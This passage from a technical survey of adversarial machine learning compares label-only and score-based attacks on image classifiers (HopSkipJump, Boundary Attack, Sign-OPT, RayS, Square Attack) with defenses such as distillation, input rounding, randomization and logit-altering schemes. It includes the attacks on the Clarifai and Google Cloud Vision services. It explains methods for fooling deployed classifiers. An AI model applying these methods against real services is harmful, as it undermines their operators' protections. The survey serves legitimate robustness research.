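HopSkipJump uses the normal in a loop because the normal at a distant boundary point does not lead straight to the nearest adversarial example. For example, if the original is at the corner of a sheet of graph paper and the boundary is a horizontal line one unit above it, the attacker might find the boundary point 3 units to the right, which is 3.16 units from the original. The nearest boundary point is directly above the original, 1 unit away.

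From (3, 1) the attacker moves 2 units along the normal, straight up to (3, 3), which is well inside the wrong-label region. The attacker then searches the line from there back to the original by repeated halving and finds that it crosses the boundary at (1, 1). The distance to the original has dropped to 1.41. Moving up 2 units and searching again gives (1/3, 1), at a distance of 1.05.

Chen and colleagues start with 100 probes per round and increase that number in proportion to the square root of the round number. For CIFAR-10, the formula gives a cosine of only 0.14 in the first round and about 0.37 in the sixtieth. Every search ends back on the boundary, so an error in one round wastes queries but doesn't spoil later rounds. On a CIFAR-10 network, the attack reached a median L2 distance of 0.56 after 1,000 queries, compared with 2.78 for the Boundary Attack.

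Chen and colleagues proved that if the attacker has the exact normal and the boundary is smooth, the loop converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. The nearest adversarial example has this property, but so can other points farther away. The team suspected that targeted attacks, which start from an arbitrary picture of the target class, sometimes get stuck at one of these farther points. The size of the final perturbation is therefore only an upper limit on the distance to the nearest adversarial example.

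### Where real boundaries depart from the derivation

The derivation assumes that the probes start exactly on the boundary, but halving always stops a little short. If the remaining distance is twice the typical size of a probe's component along the normal, about 98 percent of the probes get the same label, and with 10,000 probes in 3,072 dimensions the cosine falls from 0.82 to 0.19. Chen and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the average label from every $\phi_b$ before averaging. By the same arithmetic, this raises the cosine to about 0.55, because the nearly constant label no longer adds random noise to the estimate.

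This is also why HopSkipJump halves the line so many times. Each probe is $1/d$ of the distance to the original in length, and only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of that length lies along the normal. The search therefore has to locate the boundary to within about $d^{-3/2}$ of the distance to the original, and it stops at that precision.

A real boundary also bends. Chen and colleagues proved a bound on the resulting error for probes of length $\delta$ that start on the boundary:

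$$\cos\big(\mathbb{E}[v], \nabla S(x)\big) \ge 1 - \frac{9 L^2 \delta^2 d^2}{8\, \|\nabla S(x)\|^2}$$

$L$ limits how fast the gradient of $S$ can change. The error goes to zero as the probes shrink, because a smooth surface is nearly flat at small scales. The labels depend only on the sign of $S$, so the bound holds for any smooth function with the same sign, including the logit difference. Multiplying all logits by 100 multiplies both $L$ and the gradient by 100, so the bound doesn't change.

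Very small probes can be lost to rounding. At an L2 distance of 1 from a CIFAR-10 picture, HopSkipJump's probes change each value by about 0.000006 on a scale from 0 to 1, while one step in an 8-bit image file is about 0.004. The attack works as described on a model that accepts arbitrary decimal numbers, which is what researchers usually test. If a service accepted only 8-bit files, rounding would erase these probes, and the attacker would have to use much larger ones and accept more error from the bending of the boundary.

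The derivation also assumes that the same picture always gets the same label. If 5 percent of the answers are wrong at random, averaging needs only about 23 percent more probes to reach the same cosine. Halving is more easily disrupted, because one wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and at that error rate 18 queries have a 60 percent chance of including at least one wrong answer. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that HopSkipJump's median perturbation on MNIST grew from 0.006 to 0.022 when they changed 5 percent of the labels at random. Their own attack, which replaces halving with a search that estimates the noise as it goes, stayed at 0.006. A later section covers the further problems that randomized classifiers and very ragged boundaries cause for anyone who uses these attacks as a test.

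Some classifiers have no smooth boundary. Chen and colleagues built one by rounding every MNIST pixel to 0 or 1 and passing the result to a random forest, which is a vote among many decision trees. This system has no gradient, and the theorem doesn't apply to it. When the rounding threshold was 0.1, 96 percent of HopSkipJump's adversarial examples were within an L2 distance of 3 after 1,000 queries. When the threshold was 0.5, HopSkipJump's median distance reached 3 after 3,000 queries, while the Boundary Attack's was still 5 after 25,000. Averaging the probes probably still works because, when a pixel sits on its threshold, probes that raise it and probes that lower it get different labels. Chen and colleagues noted that "gradient direction" would need a new definition in such a case.

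They also noted that all of these attacks are limited by needing answers from close to the boundary. They suggested that an operator might hinder the attacks by restricting queries there, or by giving uncertain pictures an extra "unknown" label.

### Turning labels back into numbers

An attacker can also build a smooth substitute for the score out of labels and then apply the methods that work on scores. Ilyas and colleagues proposed making many copies of a picture, adding random noise to each, querying the model with each one, and using the share of copies that get a given label as the substitute.

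For a flat boundary, the share of noisy copies that keep the label depends only on the distance to the boundary and the amount of noise. Suppose the picture is 0.02 away and the noise has a typical size of 0.02 per value. About 84 percent of the noisy copies then keep the label "cat". If a small change brings the picture to within 0.016, the share drops to 79 percent. The attacker can tell from this drop that the picture is closer to the boundary, even though its own label hasn't changed. Making the logits a hundred times larger would not change these shares. Estimating each share takes many queries, however. With 100 copies, the random error is nearly 4 percentage points, almost as large as the 5-point drop. At a distance of 0.2, practically all copies would keep the label, and small changes to the picture would barely affect the share, just as they barely affect a distilled network's probability.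 The attacker therefore has to start near the boundary or add more noise.

Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, used a distance as their smooth quantity. For a direction $\theta$ from the original picture $x_0$, whose label is $y_0$, they defined

$$g(\theta) = \min\Big\{\lambda > 0 : f\big(x_0 + \lambda\, \theta / \|\theta\|\big) \neq y_0\Big\}$$

where $f$ returns the label. This is how far one has to go in that direction before the label changes. The label jumps from one value to another, but the distance usually changes only a little when the direction does. In two dimensions, Cheng and colleagues showed that $g$ was continuous even for a classifier made of decision trees, whose output is a set of steps.

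The attacker uses binary search to find $g(\theta)$, the distance to the decision boundary in direction $\theta$, then tilts $\theta$ slightly in a random direction and measures the distance again. If the distance falls from 3.60 to 3.58, the tilt helps. Cheng and colleagues averaged 20 such comparisons, each weighted by the size of the change, to estimate the gradient of $g$, and then moved $\theta$ to shorten the distance. On MNIST, their smallest average L2 distance was 1.01, close to the 0.99 that Carlini and Wagner's attack reached with full access to the network. On ImageNet, their distance was 3.11, compared with 1.94 for Carlini and Wagner's attack. They also found imperceptible perturbations for a classifier made of decision trees, which gradient attacks cannot handle even with full access.

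Most of the queries go into measuring distances to the decision boundary precisely, and much of that precision is unnecessary. *Sign-OPT* (2019) replaces the second measurement with a single query. The attacker tilts the direction and submits the picture at the old distance. If the label is now wrong, the new distance is shorter, and otherwise it is longer. The attacker learns whether the tilt helps but not by how much, and then averages the tilts, with a plus sign for those that help and a minus sign for those that don't.

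This is very close to HopSkipJump, although the starting point was different. Moving from a boundary point to a picture at the same distance in a tilted direction is a small sideways step, and the average of the signed steps has the same formula as $v$. The Boundary Attack also probes with sideways steps, but it uses each answer only to decide whether to move.

For L-infinity perturbations, the attacker can skip gradients and search among directions whose entries are all plus or minus 1. The RayS attack starts by brightening every pixel value and finds the distance at which the label changes. It then flips the direction's signs for a large block of pixels, keeps the flip if the distance gets shorter, and moves on to smaller and smaller blocks. Blocks save queries because neighboring pixels often need to change in the same direction. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *ADBA*, reduced the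 number of queries further by testing two candidate directions at the same distance. If only one changes the label, the attacker knows it is better without measuring the exact distance for either. They report an average of four queries per pair.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, argued that attacks of this kind approximate the gradient's signs and can match the fast gradient sign method with enough queries. They also cited evidence that getting the signs right for only the 20 to 30 percent of entries with the largest gradients is enough for success rates above 70 percent on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Equal blocks often mix pixels that should go up with ones that should go down, so their effects cancel. Liu and colleagues therefore start from a pattern based on the picture's own mixture of coarse and fine detail, and try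 to keep its regions whole as they flip signs.

They also calculated how well an attacker would do by guessing whole directions at random and keeping the best one. For a CIFAR-10 picture, their bound gives about 15 trillion guesses for an even chance of a cosine of 0.1 with the true gradient. The bound is loose, and a direct calculation from the bell curve gives about 47 million. By the formula for HopSkipJump, averaging about 50 probes at a boundary point gives the same cosine. Averaging needs far fewer because every label adds a little information about the gradient's direction, whereas guessing discards every direction but one.

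## What happened when label-only attacks met defended models?

If a label-only attack fails on a defended model, that is weak evidence of robustness unless the attack works well on ordinary models. In a December 2017 paper, Brendel and colleagues tested the Boundary Attack, which moves along the decision boundary using only labels, on both ordinary models and distilled networks.

### The Boundary Attack on undefended networks

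They attacked 1,000 random pictures from each of MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the same network designs as Carlini and Wagner, and 250 pictures from ImageNet, using three pretrained networks. Any wrong label counted as a success. For each picture, they squared the L2 size of the perturbation and divided the result by the number of pixel values, then reported the median across pictures. Squaring exaggerates differences, so the table converts their medians to ordinary L2 distances, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. A smaller distance means a stronger attack.

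| Attack | What it reads | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet (VGG-19) | ImageNet (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method | Gradient | 5.74 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | Gradient | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Carlini and Wagner | Gradient | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 |

On CIFAR-10 the Boundary Attack did as well as the best gradient attack. On the other three networks its perturbations were 15 to 28 percent larger than the best gradient attack's. Brendel and colleagues left Carlini and Wagner's attack at its default settings, so tuning it might have widened the gap. When the attacks had to produce a particular wrong class, the Boundary Attack's perturbations were larger than Carlini and Wagner's by about 5 percent on CIFAR-10, 16 percent on MNIST and 32 percent on VGG-19.

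The attack started from a picture of random noise, and the choice of noise mattered little. Ten runs on one picture ended at two different adversarial examples, both about equally far from the original.

### Distilled networks

Carlini and Wagner had already broken defensive distillation in the summer of 2016, but their attacks required the network's weights. Brendel and colleagues tested whether labels alone were enough.

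Brendel, Rauber and Bethge trained two distilled networks with Carlini and Wagner's published code and gave the Boundary Attack only each network's top predicted class. For comparison, they ran the fast gradient sign method, which found no adversarial examples for either network.

| Measure | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, median squared change per value | 0.042 | Fails | 0.000025 | Fails |
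| Boundary Attack, median squared change per value | 0.0036 | 0.0042 | 0.0000056 | 0.000013 |
| Boundary Attack, L2 distance | 1.68 | 1.81 | 0.13 | 0.20 |

Brendel and colleagues called the perturbations for the distilled and ordinary networks "fairly similar" in size. That is right for MNIST, where fooling the distilled network takes an L2 distance only 1.08 times as large. This 8 percent difference is too small to count as a gain in robustness, because the Boundary Attack had missed Carlini and Wagner's distance on the ordinary MNIST network by 28 percent.

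That description is generous for CIFAR-10, where the published figures differ by a factor of 2.3, or 1.5 in L2 distance. The gain is probably real, because Carlini and Wagner's gradient attacks also needed perturbations 1.8 times as large on their distilled CIFAR-10 network. But both teams used the same training code, so the gain might come from that code rather than from distillation in general. It is also tiny in absolute terms. An L2 distance of 0.20 over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 picture is a typical change of 0.0036 per value, slightly less than one step in an 8-bit image file.

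The comparison with the fast gradient sign method makes the contrast look as large as possible, since Carlini and Wagner's logit attack would also have succeeded on the distilled networks. The experiment's new finding was that an attacker can fool these networks without the weights or the logits.

Brendel and colleagues expected label-only attacks to work better than other attacks against randomness and "robust training", but distillation was the only published defense they tested.

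### HopSkipJump on four kinds of MNIST model

In 2019, Chen and colleagues tried HopSkipJump on a wider range of MNIST models. The attack estimates the direction across the boundary by averaging random probes. The first model was a distilled network. The second used region-based classification, which draws random pictures from a small box around the input, classifies each with an ordinary network and returns the majority label. The third was the adversarially trained network from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), whose method held up best in Athalye and colleagues' survey. The fourth was the random forest with rounded input, which has no gradient.

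| Model | Largest change allowed | Queries per picture | HopSkipJump's success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled | L-infinity 0.3 | 1,000 | 86% |
| Distilled | L-infinity 0.3 | 50,000 | 99% |
| Distilled | L2 3 | 2,000 | 91% |
| Region-based | L-infinity 0.3 | 2,000 | 82% |
| Region-based | L2 3 | 2,000 | 93% |
| Random forest, rounding at 0.5 | L2 3 | 25,000 | 99% |
| Adversarially trained | L-infinity 0.3 | 50,000 | 11.0% |

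On the distilled network, HopSkipJump did about as well as Carlini and Wagner's attack once it had 10,000 to 50,000 queries, and it needed hardly more queries than on an ordinary network. An L-infinity limit of 0.3 is lenient, since attacks on an ordinary MNIST network typically need a perturbation of only about 0.08. The 99 percent success rate therefore shows that distillation left plenty of adversarial examples within that limit, but a test this lenient could not reveal a small shift in the boundary like the one on CIFAR-10.

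Region-based classification was harder to attack. Near the boundary the random votes are almost evenly split, so labels vary between queries and cause errors in the repeated halving. Chen and colleagues therefore stopped the halving earlier, when the remaining stretch was a hundredth of the line. With this change and 10,000 to 50,000 queries, HopSkipJump broke the defense, matching a white-box attack designed for such defenses. That attack takes the ordinary network's gradient at a randomly shifted picture.

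The random forest's robustness depended heavily on the threshold for rounding each pixel to black or white. With a threshold of 0.1, raising all 784 pixels of an MNIST picture by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 0.1 × √784, or 2.8, so an attacker allowed a distance of 3 could turn every black pixel white. With a threshold of 0.5, the same limit allows the attacker to flip only 36 pure black or white pixels. The higher threshold lowered the forest's accuracy on unaltered pictures from 96 to 94.5 percent but made it much harder to attack, and this gain in robustness had nothing to do with hiding the gradient. Even so, HopSkipJump found adversarial examples within the limit for 99 percent of pictures.

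### Networks that round their input

Rounding the input also exposed a weakness in the Boundary Attack. Schott, Rauber and colleagues ran a large set of attacks on six MNIST models in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018). Three of the team had designed the Boundary Attack, so they had good reason to run it well.

Two of the six were convolutional networks, one ordinary and one that rounded every pixel to 0 or 1 before classifying. The team also tested a nearest-neighbor classifier, the published adversarially trained network, and two versions of their own design, analysis by synthesis. That design trains a separate generator for each digit and picks the digit whose generator best accounts for the picture. Finding the best match takes a search from 8,000 starting points, so the model has no convenient gradient. One version also rounds its input.

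The table gives the median L2 distance each attack needed and, in brackets, the model's accuracy when the attack could change each picture by an L2 distance of up to 1.5. For the nearest-neighbor and analysis-by-synthesis models, DeepFool used gradients that Schott and colleagues estimated from the models' scores. The last column uses the best result from any attack on each picture.

| Model | Boundary Attack | DeepFool | All L2 attacks together |
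|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 1.2 (21%) | 1.2 (18%) | 1.1 (8%) |
| Network with rounded input | 3.3 (84%) | 1.0 (11%) | 0.9 (3%) |
| Nearest neighbor | 2.9 (73%) | 1.6 (55%) | 1.5 (53%) |
| Adversarially trained | 1.4 (37%) | 9.0 (91%) | 1.4 (35%) |
| Analysis by synthesis | 2.6 (83%) | 2.4 (83%) | 2.3 (80%) |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded input | 6.0 (91%) | 1.4 (41%) | 1.3 (39%) |

With the Boundary Attack alone, rounding would have appeared to nearly triple the network's robustness. But DeepFool, using a stand-in with a slope of 1 for the rounding step, found slightly smaller perturbations than on the ordinary network. The rounded version of analysis by synthesis shows the same pattern, with a Boundary Attack distance more than four times the true upper limit.

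Rounding probably defeats the attack's small steps. A pixel can move from 0.1 to 0.4 without any effect on the label, so the attack can't detect progress until the pixel crosses 0.5. Schott and colleagues cleaned up every adversarial example for these models by moving each changed pixel back to its original value or to the threshold, whichever kept its rounded value the same. The Boundary Attack's perturbations were still large, so it had flipped many more pixels than necessary. An L2 distance of 0.9 is enough to move only three pure black or white pixels to the threshold, so the strongest attacks probably chose the grey pixels at the edges of the strokes, which lie closer to it. Chen and colleagues' random forest result also suggests that small steps are the problem, since the Boundary Attack got stuck at a much larger distance there than HopSkipJump did.

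On the version of analysis by synthesis without rounding, the Boundary Attack came within 13 percent of the best result. This model held up better than the others in L2. Besides the failed attacks, Schott and colleagues supported this with a lower bound on the L2 distance to the nearest adversarial example, which averaged 0.69 across the test pictures. The bound covers only L2 and assumes that the model's search finds the best match for each digit, which they could check only approximately. With an L-infinity limit of 0.3, their attacks cut the model's accuracy to 8 percent.

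Rounding the input helped the ordinary network under the L-infinity norm, because a change of 0.3 rarely carries an MNIST pixel across the rounding threshold. At this limit, the network kept 64 percent accuracy against all the attacks together, compared with 0 percent without rounding. Rounding moved the decision boundary farther away under L-infinity but not under L2, so a claim of robustness needs to specify the norm.

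### Randomized defenses in a larger benchmark

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Dong, Fu and colleagues compared 16 published models, eight on CIFAR-10 and eight on ImageNet, under 15 attacks. Two of the models had no defense. Two of the attacks, the Boundary Attack and an evolutionary search, used only labels and measured perturbations in L2. For the white-box attacks, the team used substitutes for missing gradients and averaged over random ones, so that the results came closer to each model's true robustness.

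The label-only results were presented as curves, and the models reportedly behaved much as they had under score-based attacks. The CIFAR-10 figures here give the accuracy that remained under two of those score-based attacks, NES and NAttack, at an L-infinity perturbation size of 8/255. NES estimates the gradient from random changes to the image, while NAttack looks for a distribution of changes that are likely to fool the model.

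| Model | Unaltered pictures | White-box attack with 20 steps | NES | NAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| JPEG compression | 80.9% | 3.2% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Random self-ensemble | 86.1% | 23.5% | 79.7% | 48.6% |
| Adversarial training | 87.3% | 48.3% | 65.5% | 48.6% |

Random self-ensemble adds random noise inside the network and averages the predictions. Under NES it looks like the best defense in the table, with 79.7 percent accuracy, but the white-box attack, which averaged the gradient over the noise, cut its accuracy to less than half of what adversarial training kept. Dong and colleagues explained that random variation in the outputs makes the attacker's estimated directions unreliable, and they found that the defense also resisted the label-only attacks.

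On ImageNet, two defenses that randomize the input had higher accuracy than the others in most of the tests with score-based and label-only attacks. Athalye and colleagues had already broken one of them, random resizing and padding, in 2018. Dong and colleagues deliberately included such broken defenses to see how they behaved against other kinds of attacker. Random resizing and padding made the model harder to attack for someone who could only submit pictures, but a white-box attacker could still find adversarial examples.

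These results seem to conflict with HopSkipJump's success against region-based classification, but the tests differed in several ways. HopSkipJump averages out a few wrong labels, whereas one chance answer can make the Boundary Attack give up a good position. Chen and colleagues also loosened their search to suit the randomness, while Dong and colleagues used the same settings for every model. The MNIST test allowed changes of 0.3 per value, about ten times the 8/255 in the CIFAR-10 table. Nobody has separated these effects in a single experiment on the two defenses.

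JPEG compression and reduced color depth also did somewhat better than an undefended network on ImageNet, and sometimes much better against query-only attacks. Neither defense is random, but both involve rounding, which erases small probes. The explanation may therefore be the same as for the Boundary Attack on rounded MNIST pictures.

### Adversarial training as the control

Adversarial training is a control here, as it was in Athalye and colleagues' survey. Unlike hiding gradients, it moves the decision boundary, so label-only attacks should leave most of its robustness gains intact.

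On MNIST at an L-infinity size of 0.3, Papernot and McDaniel had reported that the fast gradient sign method succeeded less than 1.5 percent of the time on a distilled network, but HopSkipJump, which uses only labels, succeeded 99 percent of the time on another network distilled by the same method. On the adversarially trained network, at the same size, HopSkipJump did only slightly better than a many-step gradient attack, succeeding 11.0 percent of the time compared with 7.4 percent.

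The estimates of the adversarially trained network's accuracy also agree. The paper that introduced the network reported more than 89 percent against its strongest attacks. Schott and colleagues combined all their L-infinity attacks and got 88 percent. HopSkipJump used only labels, and its success rate implies an accuracy of 87.58 percent. On a sample of 1,000 pictures, chance would move such a figure by about a point. The Boundary Attack could not have provided this check, because Chen and colleagues found that it did not work for minimizing L-infinity distance.

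But the Boundary Attack showed that the same network was much less robust in L2 than gradient attacks had suggested. DeepFool needed a median distance of 9.0 to fool it and a many-step gradient attack needed 4.8, which would make the network several times as robust as an ordinary one. The paper that introduced the network had also put the median above 5. The Boundary Attack needed only 1.4, close to the 1.2 it needed on the ordinary network. Schott and colleagues noted that they would have overestimated the network's L2 robustness without this attack. Another label-only attack, which adds black and white specks to a picture and then restores as many pixels as it can, fooled the network by changing a median of four pixels, compared with nine for the ordinary network.

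These results are consistent with the network's robustness to L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, the limit it had trained against. Turning two pixels from black to white is a change of 1.41 in L2 but 1 in L-infinity, more than three times that limit. The network's gradients were still misleading about these larger changes to a few pixels. Athalye and colleagues had found that adversarial training did not mask gradients, but they tested it on CIFAR-10 and in the norm used for training.

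Dong and colleagues reached a more favorable conclusion about other norms. In their benchmark, adversarially trained models were the most robust overall, and their protection carried over from L-infinity to L2. The datasets probably explain the disagreement. Because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, a network can resist changes of 0.3 by learning to treat grey pixels as black or white, but that doesn't help against large changes to a few pixels. CIFAR-10 photographs have values throughout the range, so a network can't use that shortcut.

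*Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack* (2025) estimated how sharply the decision boundary bends near a picture, for published robust classifiers on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Robust classifiers tended to have flatter boundaries, whichever norm they were trained on, and those with more curved boundaries tended to have lower robust accuracy. This correlation does not establish that flatness causes robustness. But averaging probes works best where the boundary is nearly flat, so the result makes it less likely that label-only attacks fail on adversarially trained networks because they can't find the right direction.

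Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries than the Boundary Attack, but adversarially trained models remain the standard hard case. Liu and colleagues included such models in their 2026 tests and reported that their attack beat earlier label-only attacks in success rate and efficiency. *GuidedRay* (2026), which searches for directions toward a chosen wrong class, reports that it stays effective against defended models on three benchmark datasets. Beating other label-only attacks shows that an attack makes better use of its queries. To show that an adversarially trained network is less robust than people thought, a label-only attack would have to push the network's accuracy below the level the best white-box attacks reach at the same perturbation size.

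## Do rounded, altered or withheld scores protect a deployed classifier?

A company that keeps its classifier's weights secret can also round the probabilities it returns, alter them, or return only the label. As long as the labels stay the same, so do the adversarial examples, but they can take longer to find. That may be enough if the company charges for queries or monitors them. How much these measures slow an attack depends on whether the attacker needs the scores.

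### Estimating a gradient from scores

A score-based attack can estimate the gradient by finite differences, from how much a score moves when the picture changes slightly. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, give a form that many attacks use:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{f(x + \mu u_i) - f(x)}{\mu}\, u_i$$

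Here $x$ is the picture, $f$ is a score the attacker wants to lower, such as the probability of "cat", $u_i$ is a random direction and $\mu$ sets the length of the probe. Each fraction is the rate at which the score changes along one direction. Directions that raise the score get positive weights and those that lower it get negative ones, so the average points roughly along the gradient, and the attacker moves the picture the opposite way. HopSkipJump averages its probes at the boundary in the same way, but it gets only the sign of each change.

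Other score-based attacks search at random instead of estimating the gradient. Square Attack, which researchers often use to test defenses, changes a square patch of the picture and keeps the change if the gap between the top two classes' scores shrinks.

Rounding disrupts both kinds of attack. Suppose a probe moves the probability of "cat" from 0.9731 to 0.9735. A service that reports two decimals returns 0.97 both times, so the measured change is zero. If every probe in the batch is this small, the estimated gradient will usually be all zeros, much like the gradient of a distilled network computed in 32-bit arithmetic.

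The attacker has several ways around this:

- **Longer probes.** A probe five times as long in the same direction takes the probability to about 0.9751, and the service returns 0.98. The measured change of 0.01 is five times too large, but it has the right sign. When probes move the probability by several hundredths, rounding acts like random noise of about 0.003 per answer, which averaging reduces. The drawback is that the network's response may no longer be close to a straight line over such distances.
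- **Starting near the boundary.** Probabilities change fastest where two classes are nearly tied. With two classes, the probe that moved the probability by 0.0004 at 0.9731 would move it by about 0.0038 at 0.5. At a random position between two rounding thresholds, it would change the reported number 38 percent of the time, up from 4 percent.
- **Treating a threshold as a boundary.** The reported number flips from 0.97 to 0.98 where the true probability is 0.975. An attacker can find a picture on that surface by repeated halving, probe around it and average the answers, as HopSkipJump does where the label flips. The result estimates the gradient of the probability.
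- **Ignoring the numbers.** Rounding leaves the label alone, so a label-only attack works as it did before.

Some operators add random noise to the scores instead. Brendel and colleagues wrote in 2017 that random elements such as dropout made it straightforward to impede a numerical gradient estimate, and that robust training can leave a flat region around each picture, which hides the gradient from finite differences as well as from backpropagation. But an attacker can average out the noise, and moderate noise doesn't stop the better random searches. In tests by Javeri and colleagues on ResNet-50, an ImageNet network, Square Attack fooled the undefended network on 99.47 percent of pictures within 1,000 queries. With noise added to the logits, the attack still succeeded on 83.52 percent, and the noise lowered the network's accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

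### Attacks on Clarifai and Google Cloud Vision

Brendel and colleagues attacked two models that Clarifai offered as a service. One recognized more than 500 brands and the other more than 10,000 celebrities. Each model returned a confidence score with each name, but the team passed only the top name to the Boundary Attack. They counted the attack as successful if the model returned a different name or none.

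Brendel and colleagues found adversarial examples for both models, though Clarifai's were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few pictures, including ones with Shell and SAP logos, needed changes as small as those on ImageNet. Most needed a mean squared change between 0.001 and 0.01, or typically 3 to 10 percent of the brightness range per pixel value, and some of these showed slightly noticeable noise. The researchers tried only a handful of pictures and did not report a success rate. The experiment shows that an attacker can succeed without Clarifai's scores, but it gives little evidence of how reliably.

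Google Cloud Vision returned scores for only a few classes, so an attacker aiming for "dog" could not see that score unless "dog" was on the list. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by starting with a picture of a dog instead of the photograph of skiers they wanted misclassified. They moved the dog picture toward the skier photograph in small steps, raising the "dog" score at each step to keep it on the list. They ended with a photograph of skiers that Google's service labeled as a dog.

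"Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information" measured how many queries an attacker needs under each restriction, using targeted attacks on an ImageNet network with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The median attack took 11,550 queries with full probabilities, 49,624 (about four times as many) with a truncated list, and about 2.7 million (more than 200 times as many) with labels alone. At the price Clarifai charged at the time, 2.7 million queries would have cost about $6,500 for one picture.

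### Why official advice still recommends limiting outputs

An early argument for rounding scores was that it would make a model harder to steal. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that an attacker can recover a simple model from its exact probabilities. A two-class logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, and the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities equals that sum. Each query therefore gives one linear equation in the unknown weights and constant. A model for MNIST pictures has 784 weights and one constant, so 785 suitable queries are enough to solve for all of them.

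Rounding the scores makes every equation slightly wrong. A probability of 0.9731 corresponds to a sum of 3.59, but rounding it to 0.97 gives 3.48. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimals made no difference to their attack. Rounding to two or three weakened it, but it still did much better than extraction from labels alone. Rounding therefore hinders extraction a little, but less than withholding the scores does.

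MITRE ATLAS, a public catalog of attacks on AI systems and measures against them, still includes reducing the precision of numerical outputs and the number of results shown. It gives these measures a broader purpose than blocking adversarial examples, stating that less detailed outputs can reduce an adversary's ability to "extract information about the model and optimize attacks for the model". This claim is about the attacker's effort, and the query counts from Ilyas and colleagues support it.

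The US National Institute of Standards and Technology is more cautious in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), the current edition of its AI 100-2 taxonomy. It lists adversarial training, randomized smoothing (classifying many noisy copies of a picture and taking a vote) and formal verification as the main kinds of mitigation for adversarial examples. All three concern the label the model gives to altered pictures. The taxonomy mentions limiting queries and detecting suspicious ones in its discussion of model theft, and warns that determined attackers with enough resources can get around these measures.

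Defenders have also hidden or distorted confidence scores to protect privacy. They wanted to stop membership inference attacks, which try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Early attacks relied on models being more confident about records they had trained on. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) instead changed each input slightly and checked whether the label stayed the same. Labels tend to be more stable around training records, and the attack worked about as well as those that read confidences. The researchers concluded that masking confidence did not prevent leaks of membership information, but that differential privacy (a training method that limits the influence of any single record) and strong L2 regularization (a penalty on large weights) reduced them.

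### Scores that point the wrong way

Some researchers accept that a service has to report confidence and try to make the reported numbers useless to an attacker. In *Adversarial Attack on Attackers* (2022), Chen, Huang and colleagues argued that customers need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. They considered score-based attacks the urgent threat because these can halve a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy within 100 queries, while label-only attacks needed thousands to have much effect.

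The AAA defense leaves the network unchanged and adjusts the logits before the service reports them. It divides the possible margins between the top two logits into intervals, for example 0 to 6 and 6 to 12, and makes the reported margin rise as the true margin falls within each interval. If a change to the picture lowers the true margin from 5 to 4, the service reports a rise from 1 to 2. A random search attack then discards the change, even though it brought the picture closer to being misclassified. AAA also adjusts the top probability to match how often the model is right, so the reported confidence is better calibrated.

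On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 and 2,500 Square Attack queries, a network with AAA kept 80.59 percent accuracy, compared with 67.44 percent for adversarial training, the best earlier defense. Chen and colleagues tested AAA against six score-based attacks and acknowledged that it does not improve worst-case robustness. The comparison with adversarial training therefore holds only for attackers who rely on scores. Against an attacker who uses labels instead, the adversarially trained network should keep most of its accuracy, but the network with AAA may not, because AAA leaves the decision boundary as close to the images as before.

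Attackers who use the scores can also adapt. Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) note in *Dashed Line Defense* that an attacker can beat the simple version of AAA by looking for higher margins instead of lower ones. Chen and colleagues also designed a version with a wavy curve, which makes the reported trend sometimes right and sometimes reversed. Fu and colleagues beat that version with an attack that lowers the reported margin until it stops falling, then raises it, and keeps alternating.

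Their own defense, the Dashed Line Defense, breaks the curve into many short pieces that jump between an upper and a lower line. On the upper line, a smaller true margin gives a smaller reported margin, and on the lower line it gives a larger one. With the default settings, true margins of 4.0, 3.9 and 3.8 are reported as 0.60, 4.53 and 0.66. An attacker whose current picture has a reported margin of 0.60 therefore rejects the other two, even though their true margins are smaller.

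Fu and colleagues proved a bound for a simplified version that picks between the two lines at random. If each step of the attack changes the margin by at most 0.5, an attacker who always takes the lower reported margin has less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of succeeding, however many queries they make. The bound doesn't cover attackers who use any other rule, so Fu and colleagues also ran four versions of Square Attack on ImageNet networks, with 2,500 queries and an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The table gives the remaining accuracy of one of those networks, WideResNet-50.

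| Attacker's rule | No defense | AAA, simple | AAA, wavy | Dashed Line Defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always accept a lower margin | 1.6% | 73.4% | 52.4% | 72.3% |
| Alternate between lowering and raising | 5.9% | 22.2% | 36.8% | 71.9% |
| Sometimes accept a worse picture | 36.4% | 70.8% | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Accept worse pictures often at first, then rarely | 58.1% | 61.9% | 55.9% | 60.9% |

Fu and colleagues present 60.9 percent as the Dashed Line Defense's worst-case accuracy. But the attack rule that produced this figure leaves even an undefended network with 58.1 percent accuracy, so the result mostly reflects the weakness of the attack.

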